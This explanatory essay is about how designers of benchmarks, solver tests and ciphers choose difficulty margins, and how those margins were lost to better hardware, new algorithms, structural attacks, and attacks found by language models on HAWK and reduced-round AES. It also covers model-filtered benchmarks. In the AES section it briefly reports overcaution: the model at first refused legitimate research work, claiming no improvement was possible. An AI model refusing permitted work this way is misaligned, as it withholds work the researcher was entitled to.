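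Hen ran two leading solvers, Kissat and CaDiCaL, on factoring problems with factors of 8 to 27 bits. Each added bit multiplied the median running time by 1.98 for Kissat and 2.03 for CaDiCaL. At 27 bits, the median was about 10^4 seconds, or nearly three hours. At these growth rates, a solver a thousand times faster could handle 9.7 to 10.1 more bits in the same time, or factors of about 37 bits. The designer can restore the original running time by adding ten bits, which makes the formula about 3.6 times as large.

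This calculation holds only for solvers that don't recognise the multiplication encoded in the formula. There are about 67 million odd numbers below 2^27, and an ordinary processor can try all of them as divisors in about a second. A solver that recognised the multiplication and recovered the product from the clauses would need about a second instead of three hours, which removes some 13 bits of margin. Hen does not propose the formulas as a way to factor numbers, and cautions that the difficulty of factoring need not carry over to a particular encoding. At these sizes, most of the difficulty comes from the encoding. By Lenstra and Verheul's formula, an RSA modulus long enough for 2026 has factors of 1,118 bits each. Hen's encoding would need more than a trillion variables for factors of that length, while a conventional multiplication circuit would need millions.

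Hen takes the close agreement between Kissat and CaDiCaL as a sign that the results don't depend on how either solver was tuned. But both solvers use clause learning, adding a clause after each dead end to avoid repeating it, so their agreement is weak evidence about solvers that work differently.

A designer can also build an instance that provably has no solution. Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove that small changes to an input never change a network's classification of it. The organisers of the verifiers' annual competition have no answer key. When verifiers disagree because of rounding, the organisers go with the majority, and when no verifier finds a counterexample, they assume that none exists. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) instead build networks for which they can prove that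 no counterexample exists. In one design, the first layers map every permitted input to the same point, so the designer can make the remaining layers as deep and wide as she likes without changing the answer. The new instances exposed rounding problems and a programming error in popular verifiers, which a majority vote could easily have missed. But this design also has a shortcut, because a verifier that detected the single point would only have to evaluate the rest of the network once.

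### Searching for hard instances

Fravel and colleagues start from no particular structure and use a program to search for formulas that are hard for solvers. An optimizer, which needs no information about how the solvers work, proposes a list of numbers. A decoder turns the list into a 3-SAT formula with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses. Three solvers attempt the formula, and the optimizer receives the fastest solver's time, taken as the median of three repetitions. It then shifts its next proposals toward lists that gave longer times. A full run repeats this 100,000 times.

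The first search used three solvers with different strengths, so that a formula would not count as hard merely because it was hard for one technique. MiniSat relies on clause learning, CaDiCaL was paired with BreakID, a program that finds symmetries, and CryptoMiniSat can also reason about odd and even counts. Two more solvers, Kissat and march, were not used in the first search. The table gives their times in seconds.

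| Formula | MiniSat | CaDiCaL with BreakID | CryptoMiniSat | Kissat | march |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, near the threshold | 0.94 | 1.06 | 6.31 | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| Hardest found by random sampling | 0.47 | 0.62 | 2.45 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Bred against the first three solvers | 12.0 | 17.8 | over 60 | 9.2 | 0.63 |
| Bred against the last four solvers | not given | 3.4 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 1.36 |

The fastest of the three solvers took 26 times as long on the best formula from the first search as on the hardest formula found by random sampling with the same number of attempts, a gain of 4.7 bits. However, the sampling did not target the threshold. Compared with the single random formula that Fravel and colleagues measured at the threshold, the gain is a factor of 13.

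The gain was much smaller for march, which examines the consequences of several possible choices before it makes one. It took only about eight times as long on this formula as on the one from random sampling. Kissat, which resembles the solvers in the portfolio, still took 9.2 seconds. When Fravel and colleagues repeated the search with march and Kissat in the portfolio, all four solvers took at least 1.36 seconds on the best formula, more than 130 times as long as on a typical random draw. Including a solver in the search therefore helps keep the formula hard for that solver, but reduces the margin against the others.

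Sometimes the hardness did transfer to another solver. In one scheduling problem with eight jobs and four machines, an instance bred against a commercial solver was also hard for Google's, which failed to finish within a minute on every attempt. But for a smaller version of the problem, an instance bred against Google's solver took that solver 18.2 seconds and the commercial one only 0.33. Instances can also overfit to the seed, the starting number that determines some solvers' random choices. One travelling salesperson instance took about ten seconds with the seeds used in the search, but only 1.3 seconds with new ones.

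When the optimizer could also choose the number of clauses, running times alone led it to a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.4, just above the threshold. The resulting formula was harder for the portfolio than 78% of the 498 formulas of similar size in the archive of the SAT Competition, the regular contest for SAT solvers. All the formulas that matched or beat it came from seven families that people had designed or written generators for, using contradictions that only show up when one considers the whole formula.

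The designer learns the correct answer when one of her own solvers finishes. This limits her to instances she has enough computing time to solve, and the search also uses time on every slow attempt along the way. The SAT experiments used about 25,000 processor-hours, including a large one-off comparison of optimizers. The reduced procedure that Fravel and colleagues recommend takes a few hundred to a few thousand. All the formulas in the table turned out to have no solution. For a general-purpose AI system, the right answer would be just "no", so the designer would have to require a proof or mix in solvable formulas to keep the system from scoring well by guessing.

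Organisers of solver competitions also see their benchmarks become easier, and they respond by replacing problems. The SAT competitions ask for new formulas every year, and MIPLIB, a library of optimisation problems, has reached its sixth edition. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl, 2026) describes an explicit rule for quantified Boolean formulas, which can also contain conditions such as "for every value of A there is a value of B". The organisers drop any formula that every solver in a set from the last few years finishes in under a second, even if it was in an earlier benchmark. They also try to avoid formulas that are too hard. From 518 formulas submitted in the most common format, they selected 130, of which 27 remained unsolved.

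Under this rule, a formula stays in the set if even one solver is slow on it. The pigeonhole formula would stay, although one solver refutes it almost instantly. The rule suits a competition, which is meant to rank solvers, but not a test meant to show that solvers cannot do something.

### What a guarantee would require

All of these margins are relative to particular solvers. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, asked what would have to be true for a designer to do better, and illustrated the question with a story. When a schoolteacher told his class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss did it almost at once. In Impagliazzo's continuation, the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with humiliating Gauss by setting a problem he can't solve. Like a benchmark designer, Grouse must be able to present the answer afterwards.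 Whether he can succeed depends on facts about computation that nobody has established.

If P equals NP, Grouse has no chance of stumping Gauss, because Gauss can quickly solve any problem whose answer the class can quickly check. Even if P and NP differ, hard instances might be so rare that finding one is itself a hard problem. Grouse might then need a week to find something that Gauss couldn't solve in a day. Similarly, Fravel and colleagues spent thousands of processor-hours finding a formula that takes 12 seconds to solve, although a better search method might have needed much less computation.

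Impagliazzo thought another possibility, which he named Pessiland, was the worst of all. There, Grouse can easily produce problems that are hard for Gauss, but can't solve them himself. A benchmark designer already has this problem when she generates random formulas at the threshold that are too large for her own solvers.

To succeed, Grouse needs a *one-way function* f, a calculation that is easy to carry out and hard to reverse. An efficient program that is given the result has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Grouse picks a secret x, computes y = f(x) and asks Gauss for any input that gives y. Grouse already knows one answer, and he can check any other by applying f. Multiplication of two large primes is a candidate for such a function.

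Conversely, suppose Grouse has any method for producing hard problems together with their answers. It must use random choices, or Gauss could run it himself. One function takes those random choices as input and outputs the problem without the answer. If Gauss could reverse this function, he could find random choices that lead to the problem in front of him, rerun Grouse's method with them and read off an answer. So if the problems are hard for him, the function must be one-way. An efficient generator of hard instances with known answers therefore exists exactly when one-way functions do.

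Gauss's strategy is also a practical attack. If a generator takes all its randomness from a 32-bit seed, it can produce at most 4.3 billion different instances, so a solver with a copy of the generator can try seeds until one reproduces the question.

With a proven one-way function and a long enough secret, the designer could make instances that are hard for every efficient program, including programs nobody has written yet. None of the other methods offers this guarantee. It would apply to any trained AI model that runs in a reasonable time. Training wouldn't help the model, because a feasible training run and the answer that follows count as one long computation, to which the same limit applies. But the guarantee is only about what happens as instances grow. It doesn't establish whether 200 bits are enough or 2,000 are needed, so the designer would still have to estimate how much computation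 it takes to solve instances of a given size. The guarantee also wouldn't cover a programming error in the verifier or a leaked secret.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo wrote that people were confident factoring was hard because more than twenty years of intense work had failed to produce a fast method. But factoring methods had improved so much in that time that he concluded nobody could choose key sizes that would still be safe twenty years later. A few years afterwards, Lenstra and Verheul did recommend sizes that far ahead, assuming that methods would keep improving at the same pace. A designer who relies on factoring today makes the same kind of assumption, though she has a longer record to support it.

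Even a proof would be of limited use to people who evaluate AI systems. To tell solvers apart, the designer would have to make the instances small enough for some solvers to succeed, and the scores would then mostly reflect how much computing power each solver has and whether it knows a good algorithm. The designer herself can answer only because she has the secret, which is why von Ahn and colleagues excluded tests that depend on one. In the most favourable of Impagliazzo's worlds, people can agree on a secret in public, so Grouse can enable every pupil except Gauss to solve the problem. Gauss would then come last in the class only because he had not received the secret.

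The abilities that evaluators usually want to measure, such as repairing software or planning an experiment, aren't based on one-way functions. A designer can plant a fault in a working program, so she knows the answer and can test a repair. But no theorem links the difficulty of finding an ordinary programming fault to that of factoring, and the planted fault may stand out from the surrounding code, much as the planted assignment does in a naive 3-SAT formula.

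## How margins against known attacks have been lost

A few well-known problems came with a published forecast of how long they would last, so we can check how accurate those forecasts were. Some problems lost their margin gradually as computers and programs improved, while others lost it when somebody found a much better algorithm. In the worst case, somebody found a structural flaw that made the problem easy to solve at any practical size.

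### Steady erosion

In August 1977, *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with RSA, then new, and its 129-digit modulus, now known as RSA-129. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that length would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994, Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors. About 600 volunteers had contributed time on some 1,600 machines over roughly eight months. The work would have taken a single computer running a million instructions a second about 5,000 years.

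Most of the error in the estimate of 40 quadrillion years was probably there from the start, though people often cite it as proof of how fast factoring improved. The 1978 paper in which Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA has a formula for the running time of the fastest factoring method they knew. For a 129-digit number it gives about 7 × 10^17 steps, or 23,000 years at a million steps a second. This is about 40 bits below the magazine's figure and within a factor of five of the number of instructions the volunteers used, although a step and an instruction aren't quite the same. The magazine's figure therefore probably came from a slower method or a mistake in the calculation.

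Later factoring records have come more slowly than Lenstra and Verheul allowed for. After the 512-bit number of 1999, researchers factored a 768-bit number in December 2009 and the 829-bit RSA-250 in February 2020, the largest RSA challenge number factored by then. RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years of computing. By the formula for the number field sieve, it is about 15 bits harder than the 1999 number, where each bit of difficulty doubles the work. Lenstra and Verheul's combined rates of improvement in hardware and algorithms allowed for 27 bits over the same period. The team that factored the 768-bit number also overestimated progress. They thought that, with some optimism, a similar academic effort might factor a 1024-bit number within ten years. Ten years later, the record was still more than 7 bits of difficulty short of that.

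The LCS35 puzzle failed in the other direction. Rivest designed it in 1999 to take 35 years to solve, marking the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The solver starts with 2 and squares it about 80 trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed 2048-bit number. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers hardly help. Rivest could compute the answer quickly because he knew the 2048-bit number's prime factors.

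Rivest assumed that a chip could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, 13 times as many by 2012 and five times as many again by 2034. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, finished the puzzle in April 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary desktop processor. He averaged about 720,000 squarings a second, nearly four times the speed Rivest had expected for 2034. Rivest had overestimated clock rates, which he thought would reach 10 gigahertz but which stalled at about half that or less. But improvements in processors and software meant that far more of each multiplication could be done per clock cycle. Rivest's estimate of the final speed was off by less than 2 bits, yet the puzzle was solved 15 years early. A second team was about to finish the same calculation after roughly two months on a purpose-built circuit.

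### A better algorithm

In October 2019, Google announced that its quantum chip Sycamore had finished a task in 200 seconds that would take Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, 10,000 years. The task was to run a random sequence of operations on 53 quantum bits and read out a million strings of 53 binary digits. Some strings are more likely than others, and a solver passes if the likely ones appear often enough in its sample.

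Google's estimate assumed a method that avoids storing the full quantum state, because the state is too large for Summit's memory. The same month, IBM researchers pointed out that the state would fit on Summit's disks, and estimated that the calculation would then take two and a half days. The new estimate removed more than 20 bits of margin on the same hardware, although IBM did not run the calculation.

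Other researchers then did the calculation with far less equipment. In 2021, Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang produced a million samples in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. They treated the circuit as a network of small tables of numbers and looked for an order of multiplying them that took little computation. They also left out most of the calculation, because the pass mark was low. Only about 0.2% of the chip's noisy output was signal, and a simulation just had to match that. By 2024, another group needed 86 seconds on 1,432 graphics processors, less time than the chip took. Compared with 10,000 years, the margin had shrunk by nearly 32 bits in five years.

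Google restored the margin by using more quantum bits. It claimed that a classical computer would take 10^25 years to do the benchmark computation run on Willow, its 2024 chip, but that figure also depends on the classical methods known at the time.

### Structural collapse

SIKE was a key-exchange scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It was based on a 2011 proposal, and on 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its competition. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed parameters in about an hour on one processor core, or about 2^43 clock cycles. The designers had meant those parameters to be as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key.

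Each party's secret in SIKE is a path through a huge network of elliptic curves. Each party publishes what its path does to certain points on the starting curve so that both can compute the same key. Earlier attacks made no effective use of this information against SIKE's parameters. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to turn it into a test of whether a guess at part of the path is correct, which lets an attacker recover the path piece by piece.

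Larger parameters did not protect against the attack. The largest set was supposed to match a 256-bit cipher key, which should have made it 2^128 times as hard to break as the smallest. Breaking it took about 21 hours, compared with about one hour for the smallest.

### HAWK

People found all of these attacks, but Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two others that a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, found with little human help. One is against HAWK, a signature scheme that had reached the third round of a later NIST competition after two years of expert review.

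HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The secret key is a set of vectors that generates the grid, and the public key gives only their lengths and the angles between them. Anyone who finds another set with the same lengths and angles can forge signatures. The hard part is finding very short vectors, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions searched. HAWK's designers expected an attack on HAWK-512, the middle parameter set, to need searches in 452 dimensions (Straznickas and Weis, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*).

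Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already published part of the attack, a proof that an attacker who knew one additional symmetry of the grid could work in a grid of about half the dimension. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said this did not affect HAWK at the time because nobody had such a symmetry. In its report on the second round, NIST wrote that earlier techniques did not appear to apply to the number system HAWK uses, and encouraged further analysis.

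Earlier attacks on related problems had used complex conjugation, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part of a number. Mythos used a different operation, which reverses the sign of the element from which HAWK's number system is built. An attacker can use this operation to compute a second, smaller grid from the public key alone. One of the shortest vectors in that grid gives the missing symmetry, which leads to a working key. For HAWK-512, the searches now take place in at most 257 dimensions.

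The table gives the estimated computation needed to recover a key. The last column shows how many years the same loss would take at a steady one bit every 18 months, the rate at which Lenstra and Verheul expected algorithms to improve.

| Parameter set | Before | After | Loss | Equivalent erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 bits | 39 years |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 bits | 63 years |
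| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 bits | 159 years |

The figures for the two larger sets count logic gates, and those for the new attack are upper limits. Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The attack does roughly halve the dimension, but measured in gates, HAWK-512 keeps 108 of its 150 bits, and attacking either of the larger sets remains far from practical.

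The attack runs from start to finish on HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers had published as a target. The Hacker News reports an expected time of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores. At three billion cycles per core per second, that is about 2^52 cycles, so each of the 2^38 steps in the table must be much larger than a cycle.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took Mythos about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's API prices. Several copies worked together, with access to mathematical software and the published literature. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found how to make it work. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas.

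Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. On 29 July, a day after publication, the designers confirmed that it roughly halves the size of the searches and withdrew the scheme. Doubling the parameters would have restored the margin, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and they said the larger version would not be competitive. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team, working with GPT-5.6, attacked HAWK using a different mathematical approach.

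The cryptographer Matthew Green found it especially worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), he described it as a more thorough application of well-known tools. If he is right, two years of expert review had not exhausted the known methods, and a forecast based on the best published attack reflected how much work people had put in as well as how hard the problem was.

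### Seven-round AES

The second attack is on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. The previous record, from 2013, was a *meet-in-the-middle* attack, in which the attacker calculates forward from the input and backward from the output and looks for a match in a large stored table. At one stage, the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look each one up. Mythos found a way to label the table entries that gives the same label whichever of the 256 values is correct, so one lookup is enough. The labels take longer to compute, but further savings made up for this. Anthropic puts the total speedup at 200 to 800 times, depending on how one measures running time.

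That is between 7.6 and 9.6 bits. Lenstra and Verheul allowed for progress in factoring of one bit every 18 months, which comes to 8.7 bits over thirteen years and matches this result almost exactly. However, they made no such allowance for symmetric ciphers.

The attack also remains impractical. It takes 2^89 operations, according to Cryptography Engineering, and the attacker must first persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. Collecting those messages would take far more work than the part that Mythos sped up.

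At first the model refused to try, saying that nobody could improve on the existing analysis of AES. The researcher replied with a few short, non-technical messages asking for new ideas worth publishing. Three days after he directed it to work on seven-round AES, the model had the central idea, and it refined the attack over the next few days. This run also cost about $100,000. A researcher who had stopped at the first refusal would have concluded that the model couldn't improve the attack.

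Checking the method took longer than discovering it, and two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. Nobody can run an attack of 2^89 operations, so they tested the complete method on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, timed the method's components on real seven-round AES, and extrapolated. Green therefore doubts how much of the speedup would remain if someone worked out every detail. The evidence is much weaker than for the attack on HAWK, where anyone can run the program and see whether the forged signature passes.

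Anthropic also reports preliminary results on other ciphers, and the gains vary widely. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work. Mythos found one that uses fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer, which reduces the computation by a factor of about 2^40. On the hash function SHA-1 and the stream cipher Salsa20, its improvements were less than a factor of ten. These results don't give designers a single erosion rate for attacks found by language models.

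### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. The most prominent describes a quantum attack on the kind of problem behind ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA, two NIST standards already in wide use. Both use structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity keeps keys short and calculations fast.

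The designers knew that this regularity might help an attacker. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the official security analysis of Kyber, the scheme from which NIST developed ML-KEM, as stating that the best known attacks did not use the lattice's structure. The new attack does use it, and runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, which means that the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as one dimension of the problem increases.

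The attack is, however, impractical at the sizes in use. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes the attack's scale as "galactic". Even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and on assumptions that favour the attacker, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The older attacks need far fewer, and even they are out of reach. This is partly because the new attack's improvement applies as each structured component grows, whereas both standards keep the components at a fixed size and reach higher security levels by adding more of them.

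The two standards have lost none of their hardness margin, because the best available attack is the same as before, but the forecast has become less certain. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and considers it an open question whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards in use. Anthropic called the result "a limited signal" that structured lattices may have further weaknesses, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, notes that Anthropic still ranks both standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

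Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, and the other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The proofs have passed an automatic check in Lean, a language for machine-readable mathematics. But Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, points out that only AI models had compared the statements checked in Lean with those in the papers, and that human mathematicians had not yet independently verified the proofs.

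A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had both claimed a result about 3-SAT with a similar gap between theory and practice. They announced that their models had disproved the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that the work needed to solve the worst 3-SAT formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the algorithm. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, a group led by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams is to check OpenAI's proof. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that neither company's algorithm leads to faster software in practice. If the proofs hold, designers of SAT benchmarks will lose a widely used assumption about very large formulas, but their formulas with 200 variables will take as long to solve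 as before.

### How much an allowance can cover

If HAWK's designers had wanted HAWK-512 to last ten years and had followed Lenstra and Verheul's rule for algorithmic progress, they would have set aside a margin of about 7 bits. Mythos removed 42 bits in 60 hours. At the steady rate the rule assumes, a 42-bit margin would have covered 63 years of progress.

A larger fixed reserve wouldn't have solved the problem, because the loss grew with the parameters. A reserve of 42 bits would have been right for HAWK-512 but much too small for HAWK-1024, which lost 106 bits. The designer has to roughly double the dimension to withstand an attack that roughly halves it. This may be easier for a benchmark designer than it was for HAWK's team, because a long test question is acceptable if some solvers can still answer it by the intended route. No practical size would have been enough against an attack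 like the one on SIKE.

CIRG recommends that cryptographic systems combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and make each one easy to replace. A benchmark designer could similarly draw instances from several unrelated families and report a score for each. A discovery that eliminated one family's margin would then leave the other margins intact.

She also has to judge how likely such a discovery is, and the famous breaks are a poor guide because people write much less about schemes that survive. AES has been a standard since 2001, and the best published key-recovery attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 reduces the work of trying every key by less than 2 bits. Green expects symmetric ciphers to hold up well against AI systems too, because their designers deliberately combine many messy operations that leave little structure to exploit.

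Large RSA keys also remain secure against ordinary computers, although a sufficiently large quantum computer could break them. By the sieve formula, factoring a 2048-bit modulus takes about 2^38 times as much work as factoring RSA-250. At the pace of the factoring records since 1999, closing that gap would take about fifty years. Green is less confident about public-key systems in general, including RSA, because they depend on a handful of neatly structured problems that too few people have studied to rule out better attacks. A puzzle invented by a benchmark designer has usually been studied far less than any of these.

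## Choosing difficulty by what current models fail

A designer who sets a cipher puzzle can estimate how many steps each known attack takes. She can't make a similar estimate for a language model that answers in words, because no known formula gives the chance that it will answer a particular question correctly. The model may get one question right because its training data contained something similar, and get another of the same length wrong because of the phrasing. She could still rely on step counts if problems that are hard for conventional solvers were also hard for language models.

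### Hard for solvers, hard for models?

Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, compared two families of SAT formulas that have nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables, about 2.67, but differ greatly in difficulty. Earlier tests of language models often used random formulas near the satisfiability threshold, where the ratio and the difficulty change together, so a model that reacted only to the ratio would seem to react to the difficulty.

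Each formula describes a network. Every link is a true-or-false variable, and every point has a rule requiring either an odd or an even number of its links to be true. Each true link counts at two points, so the counts at all the points add up to an even number. Verma chose rules that require an odd total, so the formula has no solution. A solver can prove this fairly quickly on a ladder-shaped network by working along it from one end. On an expander, a network so well connected that no small cut splits it into large parts, the length of any resolution proof grows exponentially. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose hit a median of 5,550 dead ends on expanders and 117 on ladders. Expanders were also harder for five other solvers.

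Three language models then judged whether smaller formulas had a solution. The table gives the share they judged correctly.

| Formulas | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, no solution (hardest for Glucose) | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder, no solution | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, no solution (easiest of the three for Glucose) | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random, with a solution | 92% | 100% | 38% |

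Llama 3.3 and Mistral scored 20 and 17 points higher on the ladders than on the expanders, but Llama 4 scored 32 points higher on the expanders, before rounding. For the three models together, the gap was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance.

This is limited evidence against a link between the two kinds of difficulty. The formulas had only 12 to 30 variables, and at the smaller sizes Glucose met just three to four times as many dead ends on expanders, a difference of less than 2 bits. The models also didn't have to prove their answers. Llama 4 judged almost every random formula solvable, so its scores of 100% and 0% reflect that default answer rather than ability. None of the three models is among today's strongest, and if a model were allowed to run a SAT solver, the solver's running time would matter again.

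A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in five pigeonhole formulas, which leaves the length of the shortest resolution proof unchanged. Llama 3.3 had judged all five originals correctly but got 6.7% of the shuffled versions right. Llama 4 did badly on both. A designer who estimated difficulty from proof length would have predicted no change for either model.

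### Filtering a finished dataset

Designers can't calculate how difficult a question is for a model, so they measure it by testing. In *model filtering*, they give candidate questions to a panel of current models and keep the ones the models fail.

An early example is SWAG, a 2018 test by Rowan Zellers and colleagues in which the solver chooses which of four sentences best continues a short description. They generated false continuations with one model and used others to discard those that were easy to tell from the real one. Within months, a new language model called BERT scored almost as well as people. Zellers and colleagues repeated the process with stronger models to make HellaSwag, on which people scored about 95% in 2019 and the best models less than 50%.

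AFLite, a later method, filters existing datasets. A partly trained model first turns every example into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and has each predict the answers to the rest. If enough of them get an example right, AFLite removes it, on the theory that its wording probably gives the answer away. It repeats this until a round removes few examples.

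In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues applied a version of AFLite to the test questions of four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. In one dataset, MNLI, models judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. On the questions left after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while guessing gives about 33%.

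The filtered sets were worse for ranking models because the order depended on which model had done the filtering. This was partly because scores were so close to chance that a few answers could change a model's place. Filtering also biased the ranking against models built from the same base model as the filter, which usually fell several places and never rose.

Stronger filters also kept more examples whose labels people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each MNLI example, and at least three had to agree. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the surviving examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They warn that a set built to defeat one model may no longer measure the ability the original dataset was meant to test.

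### Using people as the filter

David Rein and colleagues used people rather than particular models to judge difficulty in GPQA, their 2023 benchmark of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. So did non-experts who had or were working toward doctorates in other fields. The non-experts could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The specialists got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. The strictest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions on which the specialists agreed with the answer key and most of the non-experts failed.

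Having specialists answer each question helps catch wrong answer keys, because a second specialist is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. But it takes hours of expert time per question. The gap between expert and non-expert scores also does little to predict how hard a question will be for a model trained on the literature in all three fields. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and by early 2026 the leading models scored above 90% on the Diamond subset.

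### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark built by model filtering is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 contributors supplied its 2,500 public questions on more than a hundred subjects (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. *Nature* published the study in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026).

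Contributors first tested their questions on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models for questions without images. Every model had to fail a question that required an exact answer, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for lucky guesses. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements, and the organisers and selected reviewers then chose the final set. They also kept a private set to check whether models had been overfitted to the public questions.

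Each of the top 50 questions earned its contributor $5,000, each of the next 500 earned $500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Contributors therefore had good reason to find questions that the models would fail. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that such questions may be tricky for models without testing advanced knowledge, and they relied on reviewers to reject them. But the reviewers' instructions allowed questions below graduate level if the models failed them, as well as some trivia. A low score on HLE can therefore reflect gaps in obscure knowledge as well as weak reasoning.

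### What filtering does to the margin

Suppose a designer has 10,000 candidate questions, of which 300 have wrong answer keys that no model will match. Each of four models has an independent 50% chance of solving each of the other 9,700. The designer gives every model one attempt at each question and keeps the questions that all four fail. She keeps about 606 of the sound questions, or one in sixteen, and all 300 faulty ones.

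The panel's score of 0% on these 906 questions overstates the room for improvement, because the models failed the sound questions only by bad luck. On a fresh attempt, each model solves half of the sound questions, as it would have without the filter, and scores 33% on the whole set. About a third of the set is faulty, compared with only 3% of the candidates, so even a perfect solver would score only 67%.

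The result depends on how good the panel is. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of solving a sound question.

| Chance per model | Sound questions that survive | Share of the set that is wrong | Score on a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,329 | 11% | 27% |
| 50% | 606 | 33% | 33% |
| 70% | 79 | 79% | 15% |
| 90% | 1 | more than 99% | 0.3% |

The better the models are at the candidate questions, the more the filter selects for errors. The last set would look extremely hard, and better models would make no progress on it, because almost all of its questions are faulty. Giving each model more attempts doesn't help. If each model had three attempts, with a 50% chance of answering correctly each time, only about two sound questions would remain alongside the 300 faulty ones.

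This calculation treats every attempt as a coin toss. At the other extreme, the models might always solve half of the sound questions and never solve the other half. The filter would then keep 4,850 sound questions, only 6% of the set would be wrong, and the models would score 0% again on a second attempt.

HLE was much closer to the second case. When Phan and colleagues tested the four main panel models again on the final set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing on those could yield up to 4.8%, more than three of the four models scored. Their failures were therefore mostly repeatable, and HLE had a real margin over them on the day of release. Phan and colleagues attribute the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers, and caution that small changes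 near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

However, the filter can't show how far a question is beyond current models, because they fail both questions that the next model will solve and questions that will remain unsolved for ten years.

Filtering also makes models look overconfident. Suppose a model is 60% sure of each answer and right 60% of the time. If it repeats its mistakes and the designer keeps only the questions it failed, it will be 60% sure of answers that are all wrong. Phan and colleagues found that models gave wrong answers on HLE with high confidence, but some of this overconfidence probably comes from the filtering.

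### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

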